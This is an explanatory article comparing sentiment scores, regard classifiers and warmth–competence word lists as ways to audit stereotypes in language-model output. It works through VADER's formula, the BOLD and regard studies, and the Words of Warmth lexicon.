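# Sentiment scores and warmth–competence scores as measures of bias in generated text

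## What the two kinds of score are meant to detect

Large language models learn from human writing and repeat many of the stereotypes in it. To check a model for bias, researchers often have it write about different social groups and compare the texts. The usual measure is a sentiment score, which rates how positive or negative a text is overall. A second method, from social psychology, measures how warm (well-meaning) and how competent (able) the text makes each group look. One published study found almost no correlation between the two measures, while another found a strong one.

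The choice of score might matter in a case like the following. Suppose a user asks a model for a sentence about an accountant aged 67 and gets "She is a kind and generous colleague, and everyone in the office adores her." For an accountant aged 32, the same request returns "She is a brilliant and resourceful colleague, and everyone in the office admires her." The two sentences are about equally strong in their praise, which raises the question of whether a bias audit should treat them as the same.

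One pair of texts can't establish a pattern, since the model might write the reverse next time. But suppose that over a thousand requests it keeps describing the older accountant as kind and the younger as brilliant. An auditor checking whether the model disparages older people would find nothing to report, but this would be substantial evidence of a problem for an auditor concerned about which accountant gets promoted based on such texts.

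Language models sometimes emphasise competence when writing about men and warmth when writing about women. Wan and colleagues, cited in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025), found that AI-written reference letters for men more often mentioned "leadership" and "ability", while letters for women leaned towards traits such as "communal". In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had three models write short messages on energy and climate for men, for women and for four age bands. Messages for men and young people were more assertive, while those for women and older people dwelt more on warmth and care. Because these messages address groups rather than describe them, they are only indirect evidence about stereotypes. Islam argues that most audits rely on sentiment or similar measures, which are too coarse to detect such differences,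 and this criticism also applies to the reference letters.

### The common audit design

Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, describe the standard procedure. The auditor writes a set of prompts in versions that differ only in the group they name, so that "The woman worked as" has a twin in "The man worked as". The model completes each prompt, usually many times over, because most models choose their words partly at random and a single completion is a poor guide to the next. A program gives every completion a score. The auditor then averages the scores for each group and compares the averages:

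group gap = average score of texts about group A − average score of texts about group B

If 200 texts about each group average 0.62 and 0.55 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the gap is 0.07. Whether that gap is meaningful depends on how much the scores vary. If their standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is 0.3 in both groups, chance alone would move the gap by about 0.03 from one run of the audit to the next. A gap of 0.07 is a little over twice that, which by the usual convention is just enough to count as a real difference. With more than two groups, a single subtraction can't compare all the averages. Islam, for example, measures how spread out the averages for the four age bands are.

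An average can also hide differences in how the scores are spread. If one group gets steady mild praise and another gets a mixture of gushing and hostile texts, their average scores may be the same. Huang and colleagues, whose measure Gallegos and colleagues include in their survey, therefore compare the whole distribution of sentiment scores for each group. Gallegos and colleagues also warn that model settings, such as the length of the generated text or the amount of randomness in word choice, can change the result drastically, and can even produce contradictory findings from the same prompts and the same score.

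The design is still in use. *MASCRDM* (2026) presents a system for managing compliance risks in the training of language models, and it includes a test that scores each completion for sentiment and then computes a score for each group. But the ideal in this test is a score near zero for every group, so both accountants' descriptions depart from neutrality, even though they match perfectly by the standard of equal averages.

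An auditor can replace the sentiment score in this procedure with a warmth score or a competence score, and so measure a warmth gap and a competence gap in the same texts. *AccessEval* (2025), an audit of bias about disability, applies several scores side by side. One comes from VADER, a widely used program that computes a sentiment score from a rated word list and a few rules. Another measures regard, which is how favourably a text presents a particular group, as distinct from the tone of its words. For example, a story about a nurse who stays calm through a dreadful night can use grim words and still present the nurse favourably. *VIBE* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this distinction, and it measures the tone of a response separately from its treatment of the person or group it names.

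### Stereotype and prejudice

A stereotype is a belief about what a group is like. *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) defines it as a characteristic, good or bad, that people associate with a social category. Prejudice is an attitude towards the group, usually a negative one. Someone can believe that older people are forgetful and still be very fond of them. A sentiment score is closer to a measure of the attitude, because it records how good or bad the text sounds and not what it is about, while warmth and competence scores keep part of the content.

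Favourable stereotypes can also do harm. Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, point out that a flattering belief such as "all women are nurturing" still imposes a role that individual women may lack the talent or the wish to fill. Such a belief can also influence decisions without any ill will. A manager who thinks of older staff as kind may assign them anxious clients and give a difficult merger to someone else.

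People who hear a positive stereotype about their group often suspect the speaker of prejudice. In *Prejudice Masquerading as Praise*, Siy and Cheryan (2016) asked 82 women on a university campus to imagine a scene such as a man recruiting volunteers for a children's hospital, either with or without the remark that women are really nurturing. On a seven-point scale, women who read a compliment of this kind rated the speaker 4.19 for sexism, against 1.50 among those who did not. They were also more inclined to believe that he thought them fussy or spineless (3.62 against 2.34). Later experiments in the paper found the same suspicion among Asian Americans praised for competence, such as being good at maths. These were mostly imagined encounters with a human speaker in the United States, and readers may react differently to a chatbot's compliments. Still, the experiments are good evidence that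 positive wording does not make a stereotype harmless to the people it describes.

### The stereotype content model

The theory behind warmth and competence scores starts from the idea that people want to know whether a stranger means well and whether the stranger can act on those intentions. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002), in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, argued that people judge groups in the same way, so stereotypes vary mainly in warmth and competence. Later researchers divided warmth into sociability and trustworthiness (which many psychologists call morality), and competence into ability and assertiveness. The two parts of a dimension can differ, as in a swindler who is sociable but untrustworthy.

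In their first full study, Fiske and colleagues found that roughly half of 23 groups had a mixed stereotype, high on either warmth or competence and low on the other. They were arguing against an older view of prejudice as uniform dislike, in which a despised group is rated low on everything. The respondents, 73 students and 38 other adults, rated each group from 1 to 5 on traits such as "sincere" and "intelligent", based on how American society viewed the group rather than on their own opinions. The students rated rich people 1.7 points higher on competence than on warmth, and older people about one point higher on warmth than on competence.

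The table shows the four combinations, with example groups from that paper and from a later summary in *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model* (Nicolas, Bai and Fiske, 2022). The placements reflect widespread beliefs in the United States and don't show what the groups are actually like.

| Stereotype | Groups that surveys place there | Typical feeling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm and competent | the middle class, Canadians, the respondent's own group | admiration |
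| Warm but not competent (mixed) | older people, disabled people, housewives | pity |
| Competent but cold (mixed) | rich people, Asian people, Jewish people, feminists | envy |
| Neither warm nor competent | homeless people, poor people, welfare recipients | contempt |

Fiske and colleagues trace the pattern to social position. Groups with high status are seen as competent, and groups that seem to compete with everyone else are seen as cold. In this account, mixed stereotypes are common because they are useful. Calling a low-status group warm but incompetent justifies its position and flatters the group into accepting it.

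The labels in the table simplify the data. The students gave the "competent but cold" groups an average warmth rating of 3.12, slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Those groups were cold only compared with their own competence rating of 4.04, or with the warmth rating of 3.62 for the cluster that included older people and housewives. Some groups, such as southerners and blue-collar workers, scored in the middle and fitted none of the four combinations.

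Warmth and competence are related to valence, which is how good or bad something seems overall, whatever the reason. Competence and friendliness are both mostly good, so sentiment scores should correlate somewhat with warmth and competence scores. Nicolas and Caliskan note that the link is weak in places, since high assertiveness can become aggressiveness, which few readers take as praise.

The other complication is that descriptions differ in which traits they discuss as well as in how favorable they are. Nicolas and Caliskan report that Americans give both nurses and doctors high numerical ratings for warmth and competence, but in their own words describe mostly the warmth of nurses and the competence of doctors. Psychologists distinguish direction, which is whether a description falls at the low or high end of a dimension, from representativeness, which is the share of the description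 that concerns that dimension. The descriptions of the two accountants differ in representativeness because the older accountant's never mentions her competence.

Stereotypes are about more than warmth and competence. Nicolas and Caliskan asked three models for 50 characteristics of each of 87 social categories. Warmth and competence covered about 54% of the answers from ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63% of those from Llama 3. The rest concerned matters such as health, religious and political beliefs, appearance or foreign origin. An auditor who uses only these two dimensions will therefore miss much of what models associate with groups.

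### Correlation, reliability and validity

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It is the average, over all texts, of the product of each text's two scores, with each score expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below its average. It ranges from −1 (the points lie exactly on a falling line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (the points lie exactly on a rising line).

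The squared correlation is often easier to interpret than the correlation itself. It is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. With a correlation of 0.3, the prediction accounts for 9% of the variation. With a correlation of 0.7, which most people would call strong, it accounts for 49%, leaving about half unexplained.

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) had four to seven people rate each of 1,633 pairs of a sentence and its target, the person or group the sentence was about. They split the ratings randomly into two halves, correlated the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average correlation was 0.76 for trust, 0.68 for sociability and 0.56 for competence, so people agreed least about how competent a sentence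 made its target look.

Low reliability limits how strongly two scores can correlate, because the random error in one is unrelated to the other. In standard test theory, the limit is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a competence measure had a reliability of 0.56 and the sentiment score had no random error, their correlation would be expected to be at most about 0.75, even if both measured the same quality. (The limit is somewhat higher for the ratings of Ayesh and colleagues, because the average of all the raters is more reliable than the average of half of them.) A weak correlation may therefore mean that two scores measure different things, or only that one of them is noisy.

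A score is valid if it measures what its user takes it to measure. VADER is perfectly repeatable, since it always gives the same sentence the same score, but an auditor who reads its low score for the story of the calm nurse as an insult to nurses has drawn an invalid conclusion. A high correlation between two scores does not show that either is valid, because both may depend on something irrelevant, such as the length of the text.

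### Two forms of the question

Sentiment scores and warmth–competence scores can agree about individual texts or about groups. Text-level correlation measures the first kind of agreement, which is whether texts with higher sentiment scores also tend to have higher warmth or competence scores. To check the second, an auditor computes the gap between groups with each score and sees whether the results agree on which group is portrayed less favorably, and by roughly how much.

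In the survey by Fiske and colleagues, the strength of a correlation depended heavily on the unit of comparison. Across the average ratings for the 23 groups, students' ratings of how much a group competes with others correlated at −0.68 with their ratings of its warmth. The correlation was only −0.22 when calculated separately for each student and then averaged. Averaging ratings over many people cancels their individual differences and leaves what they have in common.

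Generated texts differ for many reasons unrelated to the group in the prompt. For example, one may concern a funeral and another a prize. This variation affects the correlation between sentiment scores and warmth or competence scores across individual texts. When every group gets the same prompts, averaging over texts removes most of it from the gap between groups. An auditor who hopes to use a sentiment score in place of warmth and competence scores needs the group gap in sentiment to agree with the gaps in warmth and competence.

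## How a text gets a sentiment score or a regard score

A sentiment gap can substitute for gaps in warmth and competence only if the score responds to the kind of praise that differs between the groups. Anyone can check this by hand for VADER, because it uses only a list of rated words and some simple arithmetic. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) presented VADER as a tool for social media posts, and researchers later adopted it to audit language models.

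### The word list

Hutto and Gilbert gathered more than 9,000 candidate words, emoticons, abbreviations and slang terms, and paid ten people to rate each one from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). The raters saw each term without a surrounding sentence, and Hutto and Gilbert asked them to pick the rating they thought most other people would choose. Hutto and Gilbert then dropped every term that had an average rating of zero or on which the raters disagreed widely, which left about 7,500. "Okay" has a rating of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

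A blog post, also titled *VADER*, reproduces a few lines of the list with the individual ratings. Eight raters gave "love" a 3 and two gave it a 4, so its rating is 3.2. "Hateful" averages −2.2 even though one rater gave it +1. According to *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, part of the documentation for the official vaderSentiment package, the program uses only the average, so such disagreements don't affect a text's score. Each word gets one number on the same scale, whether it describes kindness or brilliance, so the list doesn't record what the word praises or condemns.

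### The rules and the formula

The program adjusts the ratings for context. Two experts read 800 tweets closely to find out which features of a sentence matter. Hutto and Gilbert then wrote variants of 30 tweets, adding capitals, exclamation marks or words like "extremely", and asked 30 people to rate how strong the feeling was. Several of the constants in the table come from the average changes in these people's ratings. The table uses the values in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, which is the version of the program in a popular toolkit for the programming language Python.

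| Feature of the text | Adjustment | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation among the three preceding words | multiply the rating by −0.74 | "not good": 1.9 becomes −1.41 |
| Intensifier just before the word | move the rating 0.293 away from zero | "very good": 2.19 |
| Weakener just before the word | move the rating 0.293 towards zero | "slightly good": 1.61 |
| Word in capitals, others not | move the rating 0.733 away from zero | "GOOD": 2.63 |
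| "But" | halve the ratings before it, multiply those after it by 1.5 | see below |
| Exclamation marks, up to four | move the total 0.292 away from zero for each | "good!": 2.19 |

The program adds up the adjusted ratings to get a sum, S, and converts it to a number between −1 and 1, called the compound score:

compound score = S / √(S² + 15)

One of Hutto and Gilbert's examples is "The food here is great, but the service is horrible." The "but" rule lowers the rating of "great" from 3.1 to 1.55 and that of "horrible" from −2.5 to −3.75. The sum is −2.2 and the compound score is −0.49. Without the rule, the sum would be 0.6 and the score 0.15, so the rule changes the result from mildly positive to clearly negative. That seems right for a restaurant review, where the part after "but" usually gives the overall judgment.

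In vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example*, "The book was good" scores 0.44 and "At least it isn't a horrible book" scores 0.43, although the second is fainter praise. On the same page, a sentence calling someone "smart, handsome, and funny" scores 0.832, and adding "very" before "smart" raises the score to 0.855. The increase is about twice what one intensifier should produce, because the code also applies "very", at slightly reduced strength, to "handsome", two words further on.

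Despite these oddities, VADER did well on the texts it was made for. Hutto and Gilbert compared its scores for about 4,200 tweets with the average rating of 20 people and found a correlation of 0.88, about the same as for an individual human rater. This is good evidence that VADER tracks the overall tone of a tweet. But the raters were judging sentiment intensity, so the result doesn't show whether tone is a good guide to stereotypes.

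### Scoring praise for warmth and praise for competence

"Her colleagues love her" praises someone's warmth, and "She is a great engineer" praises her competence. Each sentence contains one rated word, so the calculation is short:

"love": 3.2 / √(3.2² + 15) = 0.637

"great": 3.1 / √(3.1² + 15) = 0.625

The difference is 0.012. Changing the first sentence to the past tense has a larger effect, because "loved" is rated 2.9, which lowers the score to 0.599.

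Neither "engineer" nor "listener" has a rating, so "She is a great listener" also scores 0.625, although it praises a different quality. If a model described a thousand women as great listeners and a thousand men as great engineers, the sentiment gap would be zero, because the words that carry the stereotype add nothing to the sum.

A difference in content can also produce a sentiment gap by accident. Suppose raters gave higher scores to the words for warmth that a model tends to use than to its words for competence. The group described as warm would then get a higher average, and an auditor would naturally conclude that the model's output was more favourable to that group, when the real difference was in the qualities it attributed to each group. The same stereotype can therefore produce a large sentiment gap or none.

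### Long texts

The formula compresses large sums much more than small ones:

| Sum of adjusted ratings (S) | Compound score |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 0.995 |

The three adjectives in "smart, handsome, and funny" must add up to about 5.8 to produce a score of 0.832. Ten such words bring a text's sum to near 20, which a reference letter could easily reach. Doubling the praise in a short text, from a sum of 2 to 4, raises the score by 0.26, while doubling it in a letter, from 20 to 40, raises the score by only 0.014.

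A larger sum always gives a higher score, so the compression preserves the ranking of individual texts, but it can reverse the ranking of two groups' averages. Suppose ten letters about one group each have a sum of 10, for an average score of 0.93. Of ten letters about another group, nine have a sum of 40 and one has no rated words. Their average is 0.90, even though their combined sum is more than three times as large. For long texts, the average compound score depends mostly on how many of the texts are not clearly positive, and very little on how positive the others are.

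Compression can also weaken an ordinary correlation between the score and another measure. Long favourable texts cluster between 0.9 and 1, even when their scores on the other measure still vary. A rank correlation avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the texts.

Some of the rules also work badly beyond a sentence or two. Hutto and colleagues' code applies the "but" rule to the first "but" in the whole text, so a "but" in the opening line of a letter multiplies every later rating by 1.5. When a word recurs, the code also wrongly uses the context of its first appearance. In "The food was not good. The service was good." it treats both uses of "good" as negated and gives a score of −0.59. Using the correct context for each would give 0.13.

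An auditor can avoid most of this by scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results, and the demonstration that comes with vaderSentiment splits long texts this way. The average reflects tone per sentence and no longer rises with length. But a sentence without rated words scores zero, so a letter with several sentences about dates and job titles will score lower than one without them, even if the praise in both is identical.

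### The missing target

VADER adds up the ratings of all the words in a text, whatever they describe. "The view from her office was great" scores 0.625, the same as the sentence about the engineer. If a model set its stories about one group in pleasant places and its stories about another in hospitals, a sentiment gap could appear even if the stories contained no favourable or unfavourable remarks about anyone.

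How much this matters depends on the prompt. When an auditor asks for a one-sentence description of a person, most of the evaluative words will be about that person, but in a story many of them will be about the weather, the plot or other characters. Splitting the text into sentences doesn't solve the problem, because the program still can't link "great" to the view.

### Trained classifiers

The main alternative to a word list is a classifier trained on examples. Its developers collect texts that people have labelled positive or negative, such as film reviews, and a learning algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs mostly match the labels. In 2014, Hutto and Gilbert compared VADER with several relatively simple classifiers on tweets, film reviews, product reviews and newspaper opinion pieces. They report that in three cases out of four, VADER did at least as well on unfamiliar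 kinds of text as the classifiers did on the kind they were trained on. More recent classifiers often start from a neural network such as BERT, a Google language model that has already learned a great deal about how words combine.

These classifiers can pick up on phrases that no word list would anticipate, but they are harder to inspect because nobody can trace a score back to a few ratings, as they can with VADER. Their output is also easy to misread. Many report a probability, so a score of 0.99 means that the classifier is nearly certain that the text is positive, and mild but unmistakable praise can score as high as lavish praise. Some classifiers also change their score when only the name of a group in a sentence changes, a serious problem for a bias audit that a later section covers.

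A trained sentiment classifier usually doesn't measure sentiment toward a particular person or group, unless its training labels concern that target. Even then, its output runs from negative to positive, so it doesn't score warmth and competence separately.

### From scores to a bias figure

The simplest measure of bias is the group gap. In 2020, Huang and colleagues proposed using the Wasserstein distance instead, which compares whole distributions of scores. It measures how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of the other's. When both groups have the same number of texts, the auditor sorts each group's scores, pairs them in order from lowest to highest, and averages the absolute differences.

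Suppose four texts about one group all score 0.5, while four about another score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, so the group gap is zero. But each score in the first group differs from its pair in the second by 0.4, so the distance is 0.4.

Chance differences can raise or lower the group gap, but they can only increase the distance, so even two batches of texts from the same prompt will almost always be some distance apart. An auditor can estimate this baseline by randomly shuffling the group labels and recalculating the distance many times, then check whether the real distance is unusually large by comparison. Neither the gap nor the distance can recover information that the scores have lost. The texts about great listeners and great engineers receive the same scores, so both measures are zero.

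In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) applied sentiment scores on a much larger scale. They took the openings of Wikipedia sentences, such as "Over the years, Isaac Hayes was able", and had three language models of the time continue them. The 23,679 prompts cover 43 groups across professions, gender, race, religion and political ideology. For gender, they used only actors and actresses, so that they would not mistake differences between occupations for differences between men and women. They compared the generated text with the original Wikipedia sentences, and most of the models showed larger differences between groups than Wikipedia did.

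Before scoring the texts, Dhamala and colleagues replaced people's names with "Person", and the names of religions, professions and ideologies with "XYZ". The names therefore could not affect VADER's scores or the human ratings used to check them. Dhamala and colleagues also had crowd workers rate texts on each quality the automatic measures covered, and they report that the measures agreed with the human ratings. As with the tweets, this agreement is a reason to trust VADER as a measure of tone, but it does not show how much of a stereotype appears in the tone.

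*BOLD* also turned VADER's scores into labels, counting a text as positive at 0.5 or above and negative at −0.5 or below. vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* gives the same limits as typical, but Hutto and Gilbert's paper used 0.05 and −0.05. The choice has a large effect on short texts. A text reaches 0.5 once its ratings add up to about 2.24. One "great" is enough, but "The book was good" falls short, so it is neutral by *BOLD*'s limits and positive by Hutto and Gilbert's. Two auditors using different limits could run the same program on the same texts and report quite different shares of positive descriptions.

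*BOLD* includes another way of combining word ratings that avoids the compression of long texts. For qualities such as valence, Dhamala and colleagues rescale the ratings to run from −1 to 1 and take a weighted average in which strong words count for more:

text score = Σ sgn(w) w² / Σ |w|

Here w is the rating of a word, and sgn(w) is 1 for a positive rating and −1 for a negative one. Two words rated 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.68, whereas a plain average would give 0.5. Repeating the text leaves the result unchanged because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. Like VADER's sum, this average doesn't measure sentiment toward a particular target.

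DeepMind's 2021 report on its language model Gopher also compared sentiment across groups, but used a trained classifier instead of the VADER word list. Researchers still use VADER, for example in the *AccessEval* audit.

### Regard

Researchers developed the idea of regard because they were dissatisfied with sentiment scores. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) had the language model GPT-2 complete phrases about different groups. It continued "The Black man worked as" with "a pimp for 15 years", but described the White man as having worked as a police officer, judge, prosecutor and president of the United States. When they ran two popular sentiment programs on the sentence about the pimp, with the group replaced by "XYZ", both rated it neutral. The sentence contains no obviously negative adjective, and its effect depends on what readers think of the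 occupation.

They therefore proposed labelling texts for regard, as negative, neutral or positive, and counted a model as biased if its sentences cause readers to think more highly of one group than of another. Two of their examples show how regard and sentiment can differ. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had passed away" is negative in sentiment, since it reports a death, but positive in regard. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" is positive in sentiment but negative in regard.

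To compare the two measures, Sheng and colleagues wrote ten phrases for each of six groups (women and men, Black and White people, gay and straight people). Five of the phrases led into remarks about respect, such as "XYZ was known for", and five led into an occupation, such as "XYZ worked as". GPT-2 completed each of the 60 prompts 100 times. From each set of 100, the researchers picked three completions that VADER scored as positive and three that it scored as negative, 360 in total. Three annotators labelled every text for sentiment and regard, without seeing which group it was about.

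The annotators also had categories for texts that didn't fit the negative, neutral or positive labels. Sheng and colleagues kept only the 302 texts for which a majority chose one of these three labels. On these labels, the correlation between annotators was 0.76 for sentiment and 0.80 for regard. People can therefore judge regard about as consistently as sentiment, even though judging regard requires them to consider social perceptions as well as wording.

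The table gives the rank correlations that Sheng and colleagues found.

| Comparison | Respect prompts | Occupation prompts | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human sentiment labels and human regard labels | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| VADER and human sentiment labels | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| VADER and human regard labels | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

For texts about respect, people's judgements of sentiment and regard were almost interchangeable. Such texts are full of adjectives about the person, so their tone mostly matches how they portray the person. VADER's lower correlation with regard on these texts (0.69) comes mainly from its errors in measuring tone. For texts about occupations, even a program that exactly matched people's sentiment labels would correlate with their regard labels at only 0.70. Sentences about jobs tend to use neutral words, and readers base their judgement on what they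 know about the job.

These correlations are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary sample of generated text. The researchers chose only texts that VADER had scored as positive or negative, and sampling the two ends of a scale usually strengthens a correlation. Leaving out neutral texts also excluded the cases that motivated the study, such as a sentence about a pimp that VADER rated neutral. The correlation between the human labels may also be higher because the annotators labelled each text for both qualities. An annotator who misread a sentence would tend to get both labels wrong in the same direction.

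### The regard classifier

Labelling thousands of texts by hand is too slow for an audit, so Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier to predict regard. They fine-tuned BERT on 212 of the labelled texts, keeping 60 for development and 30 for the final test. Its accuracy on the test texts was 79%, averaged over five training runs. VADER's sentiment labels, treated as regard labels, were 57% accurate, and those from TextBlob, another sentiment program, were 50% accurate.

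With only thirty test texts, an accuracy of 79% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, by the usual calculation. Repeating the training doesn't reduce this margin, because the test texts stay the same. The classifier also did better on the development texts, with 81% accuracy against 63% for VADER. It is therefore probably better than VADER at this task, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

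A classifier that gets around one in five texts wrong can distort the measured gap between groups. If it makes the same kinds of mistakes for every group, the errors will mostly make the gap look smaller. If it makes more mistakes about some groups than others, it can create a gap that isn't in the texts.

Sheng and colleagues then applied VADER and the classifier to 500 GPT-2 texts for each group and type of prompt. The two methods usually agreed on which of two groups was portrayed more negatively, but the classifier found larger differences in the share of negative texts. Black people and gay people had more negative texts after both respect and occupation prompts, while men had more after respect prompts and women had more after occupation prompts. "Prostitute" came up often as an occupation. Sheng and colleagues conclude that audits using mainly sentiment scores may underestimate bias.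 The low correlation for occupations supports this, but a larger gap is not necessarily more accurate, and the classifier was trained on only 212 examples.

The training data also limit where an auditor can use the classifier. In *BOLD*, Dhamala and colleagues used it only on texts about men and women and about Black and White Americans, because it had learned from texts about few groups. An auditor who wanted to compare the accountants aged 32 and 67 would first have to check that the classifier worked for descriptions of age.

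### One scale for every kind of praise

Unlike a sentiment score, a regard score is meant to measure the attitude toward a particular person or group. It also reflects social standing, since someone described as a judge gets a better label than someone described as a pimp, even when the adjectives don't differ. In the stereotype content model, people see high-status groups as competent, so regard may capture some differences in perceived competence that a sentiment score misses.

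But regard still places every text on a single scale from unfavourable to favourable. One of Sheng and colleagues' examples of positive regard is "XYZ was very kind-hearted and was always helpful." A sentence calling XYZ a brilliant engineer would presumably get the same label, as would the descriptions of the two accountants. With only three labels, regard also can't show that one compliment is stronger than another. When a text describes someone as kind but hopeless at the job, the annotator has to weigh the compliment against the insult and choose one label for both.

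## Scoring warmth and competence with word lists

An auditor who scores warmth and competence separately can record that a text makes someone look kind but incompetent, without deciding which remark matters more. The simplest method, like VADER, looks up each word in a list, but this list shows whether the word concerns warmth or competence and whether it indicates a high or low level. For example, "friendly" counts as high warmth and "unintelligent" as low competence.

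### Direction and representativeness

From these counts, the program computes two figures for each dimension:

direction = (high words − low words) / all words on the dimension

representativeness = words on the dimension / all trait words in the text

Suppose a model writes, "She is friendly, sincere and fair but rather shy, and she is intelligent." All five trait words appear in the lists that Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021) published in *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*. Four are warmth words, with "shy" at the low end, and "intelligent" is a competence word.

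| Dimension | High words | Low words | Direction | Representativeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5 | 4 / 5 = 0.8 |
| Competence | 1 | 0 | (1 − 0) / 1 = 1 | 1 / 5 = 0.2 |

The direction scores make the woman look more competent than warm, because the only word about her competence is favourable. The representativeness scores show that the description is mostly about her warmth. Both figures are correct, but an auditor who reported only one would misrepresent the sentence.

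A text without any words about competence has no competence direction, because the formula would divide zero by zero. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske treat such scores as missing, which can hide differences between groups. Suppose 90 of 100 descriptions of younger accountants mention competence but only 20 of 100 descriptions of older accountants do, and every mention is favourable. The average direction is 1 for both groups, so the difference appears only in representativeness.

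Some researchers use a single figure instead. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2022), in *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text*, describe a method from McKee and colleagues that subtracts the number of low words from the number of high words and divides by the length of the text. If the program divides by the number of trait words instead, the result equals direction times representativeness. In the example, that gives 0.4 for warmth and 0.2 for competence, which reverses the order given by direction. The single figure also doesn't show whether a description is mixed. One favourable word among five trait words scores 0.2, and so do three favourable words and two unfavourable ones.

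There is some evidence that representativeness, or how much of a description concerns a given dimension, matters to people's judgements. In 2022, Nicolas and colleagues asked 402 people to describe social groups in three words each and then rate how society sees those groups. When none of the three words concerned competence, a group rated one standard deviation higher on competence got an overall evaluation about 0.18 standard deviations higher. When all three did, the evaluation was 0.32 standard deviations higher. For warmth, the increase was smaller, from 0.34 to 0.43, and only just distinguishable from chance.

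### Lists expanded from seed words

Nicolas, Bai and Fiske began with 341 "seed" words, most of which psychologists had already used to measure sociability, morality, ability, assertiveness, status and beliefs. They then asked 201 Americans to list characteristics of groups such as wealthy or elderly people, and found that the seed words covered only 20% of the answers. The seed words included "thief", for example, but not "robber".

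To fill such gaps, they used WordNet, a database that links English words to their synonyms, antonyms and other relations. They also added lists for other topics, such as health and appearance. The final version has 14,449 words in 28 lists and covered 84% of the answers from a new sample of 251 people.

The expansion left some lists unbalanced. The morality list has 1,865 low words and only 477 high ones, while the ability list has 611 high words and 303 low ones. Accidental matches, such as words used in a different sense, may therefore make people look less moral and more able than the text implies. The size of this effect depends on how often the words occur. Each word also counts equally, so a mild term for sociability affects the score as much as a strong one.

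Nicolas, Bai and Fiske tested the lists on 500 newspaper obituaries, in which two people had rated the dead person's qualities. Direction correlated with these ratings at 0.39 for ability, 0.34 for sociability, 0.29 for assertiveness and 0.26 for morality. Correcting for disagreement between the raters raises these figures to about 0.45–0.55. The lists therefore measure something readers notice, but not very accurately. Obituaries are a hard test because almost everything in them is positive, but an auditor of model-written reference letters would face much the same difficulty.

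### Words of Warmth

The main alternative is to have people rate every word. For *Words of Warmth*, Mohammad (2025) asked crowd workers to rate more than 26,000 English words on two scales from −3 to 3, one for how trustworthy or untrustworthy a feeling the word suggests and one for how sociable or unsociable. Words received about eleven ratings for trust and eight for sociability on average, and each word's score on a scale is the mean of its ratings.

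The split-half reliability is above 0.94 for both warmth and competence, so another set of similar raters would probably produce nearly the same list. This is much higher than the 0.56 to 0.76 that Ayesh and colleagues found when people rated a person or group in a sentence. One likely reason is that the words range from "stalker" to "consoler", and raters easily agree about such extremes. But a text's score also depends on how the words combine and whom they describe.

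To get a single warmth score, Mohammad takes whichever of the two ratings is further from zero:

warmth = trust if |trust| > |sociability|, otherwise sociability

"Uplifting" has a sociability rating of 3 and a trust rating of 0.67, so its warmth score is 3. "Birdbrain" has ratings of −1.71 for sociability and −2.62 for trust, so its warmth score is −2.62. Mohammad reasons that someone can seem warm by being either kind or honest.

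The rule of using whichever rating is farther from zero works less well when the sociability and trust ratings have opposite signs. Suppose a word for a charming swindler had a sociability rating of 2.0 and a trust rating of −2.1. Its warmth score would be −2.1, but if one or two raters had rated its trust slightly higher, the score would be 2.0. An average of the two ratings would be close to zero in both cases. Mohammad also publishes the separate ratings, so an auditor who wants to distinguish sociability from trust can use those instead.

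The rule also leaves only 10.5% of the words neutral for warmth, whereas about 39% are neutral for trust. Many of the non-neutral words have little to do with character. For example, "sundeck" has a warmth score of 1.88 and "bacteria" has one of −2.11. Setting a story on a sundeck could therefore raise its characters' warmth scores, just as describing a pleasant view can raise a VADER score.

A warmth score of zero is a poor standard of neutrality. In Mohammad's analysis of 3.1 million tweets, warm words were far more common than cold ones, so the average tweet scored well above zero. Mohammad recommends comparing large amounts of text and warns against drawing conclusions about single sentences. Comparing group averages in a bias audit fits this advice if each group has enough text.

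### How the lists depend on sentiment

Mohammad took the words from the NRC VAD Lexicon, a list made for research on emotion. It rates words for valence, arousal (how calm or excited a word feels) and dominance (how much power or control it suggests). To get words with emotional associations, Mohammad left out those with a valence between −0.2 and 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, which removed about four in ten of the lexicon's 44,000 single words.

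If a model conveys a stereotype mainly through neutral words, Words of Warmth will probably miss it for the same reason a sentiment list does. Its word selection also removes the middle of the valence scale, which probably strengthens the correlation between valence and warmth.

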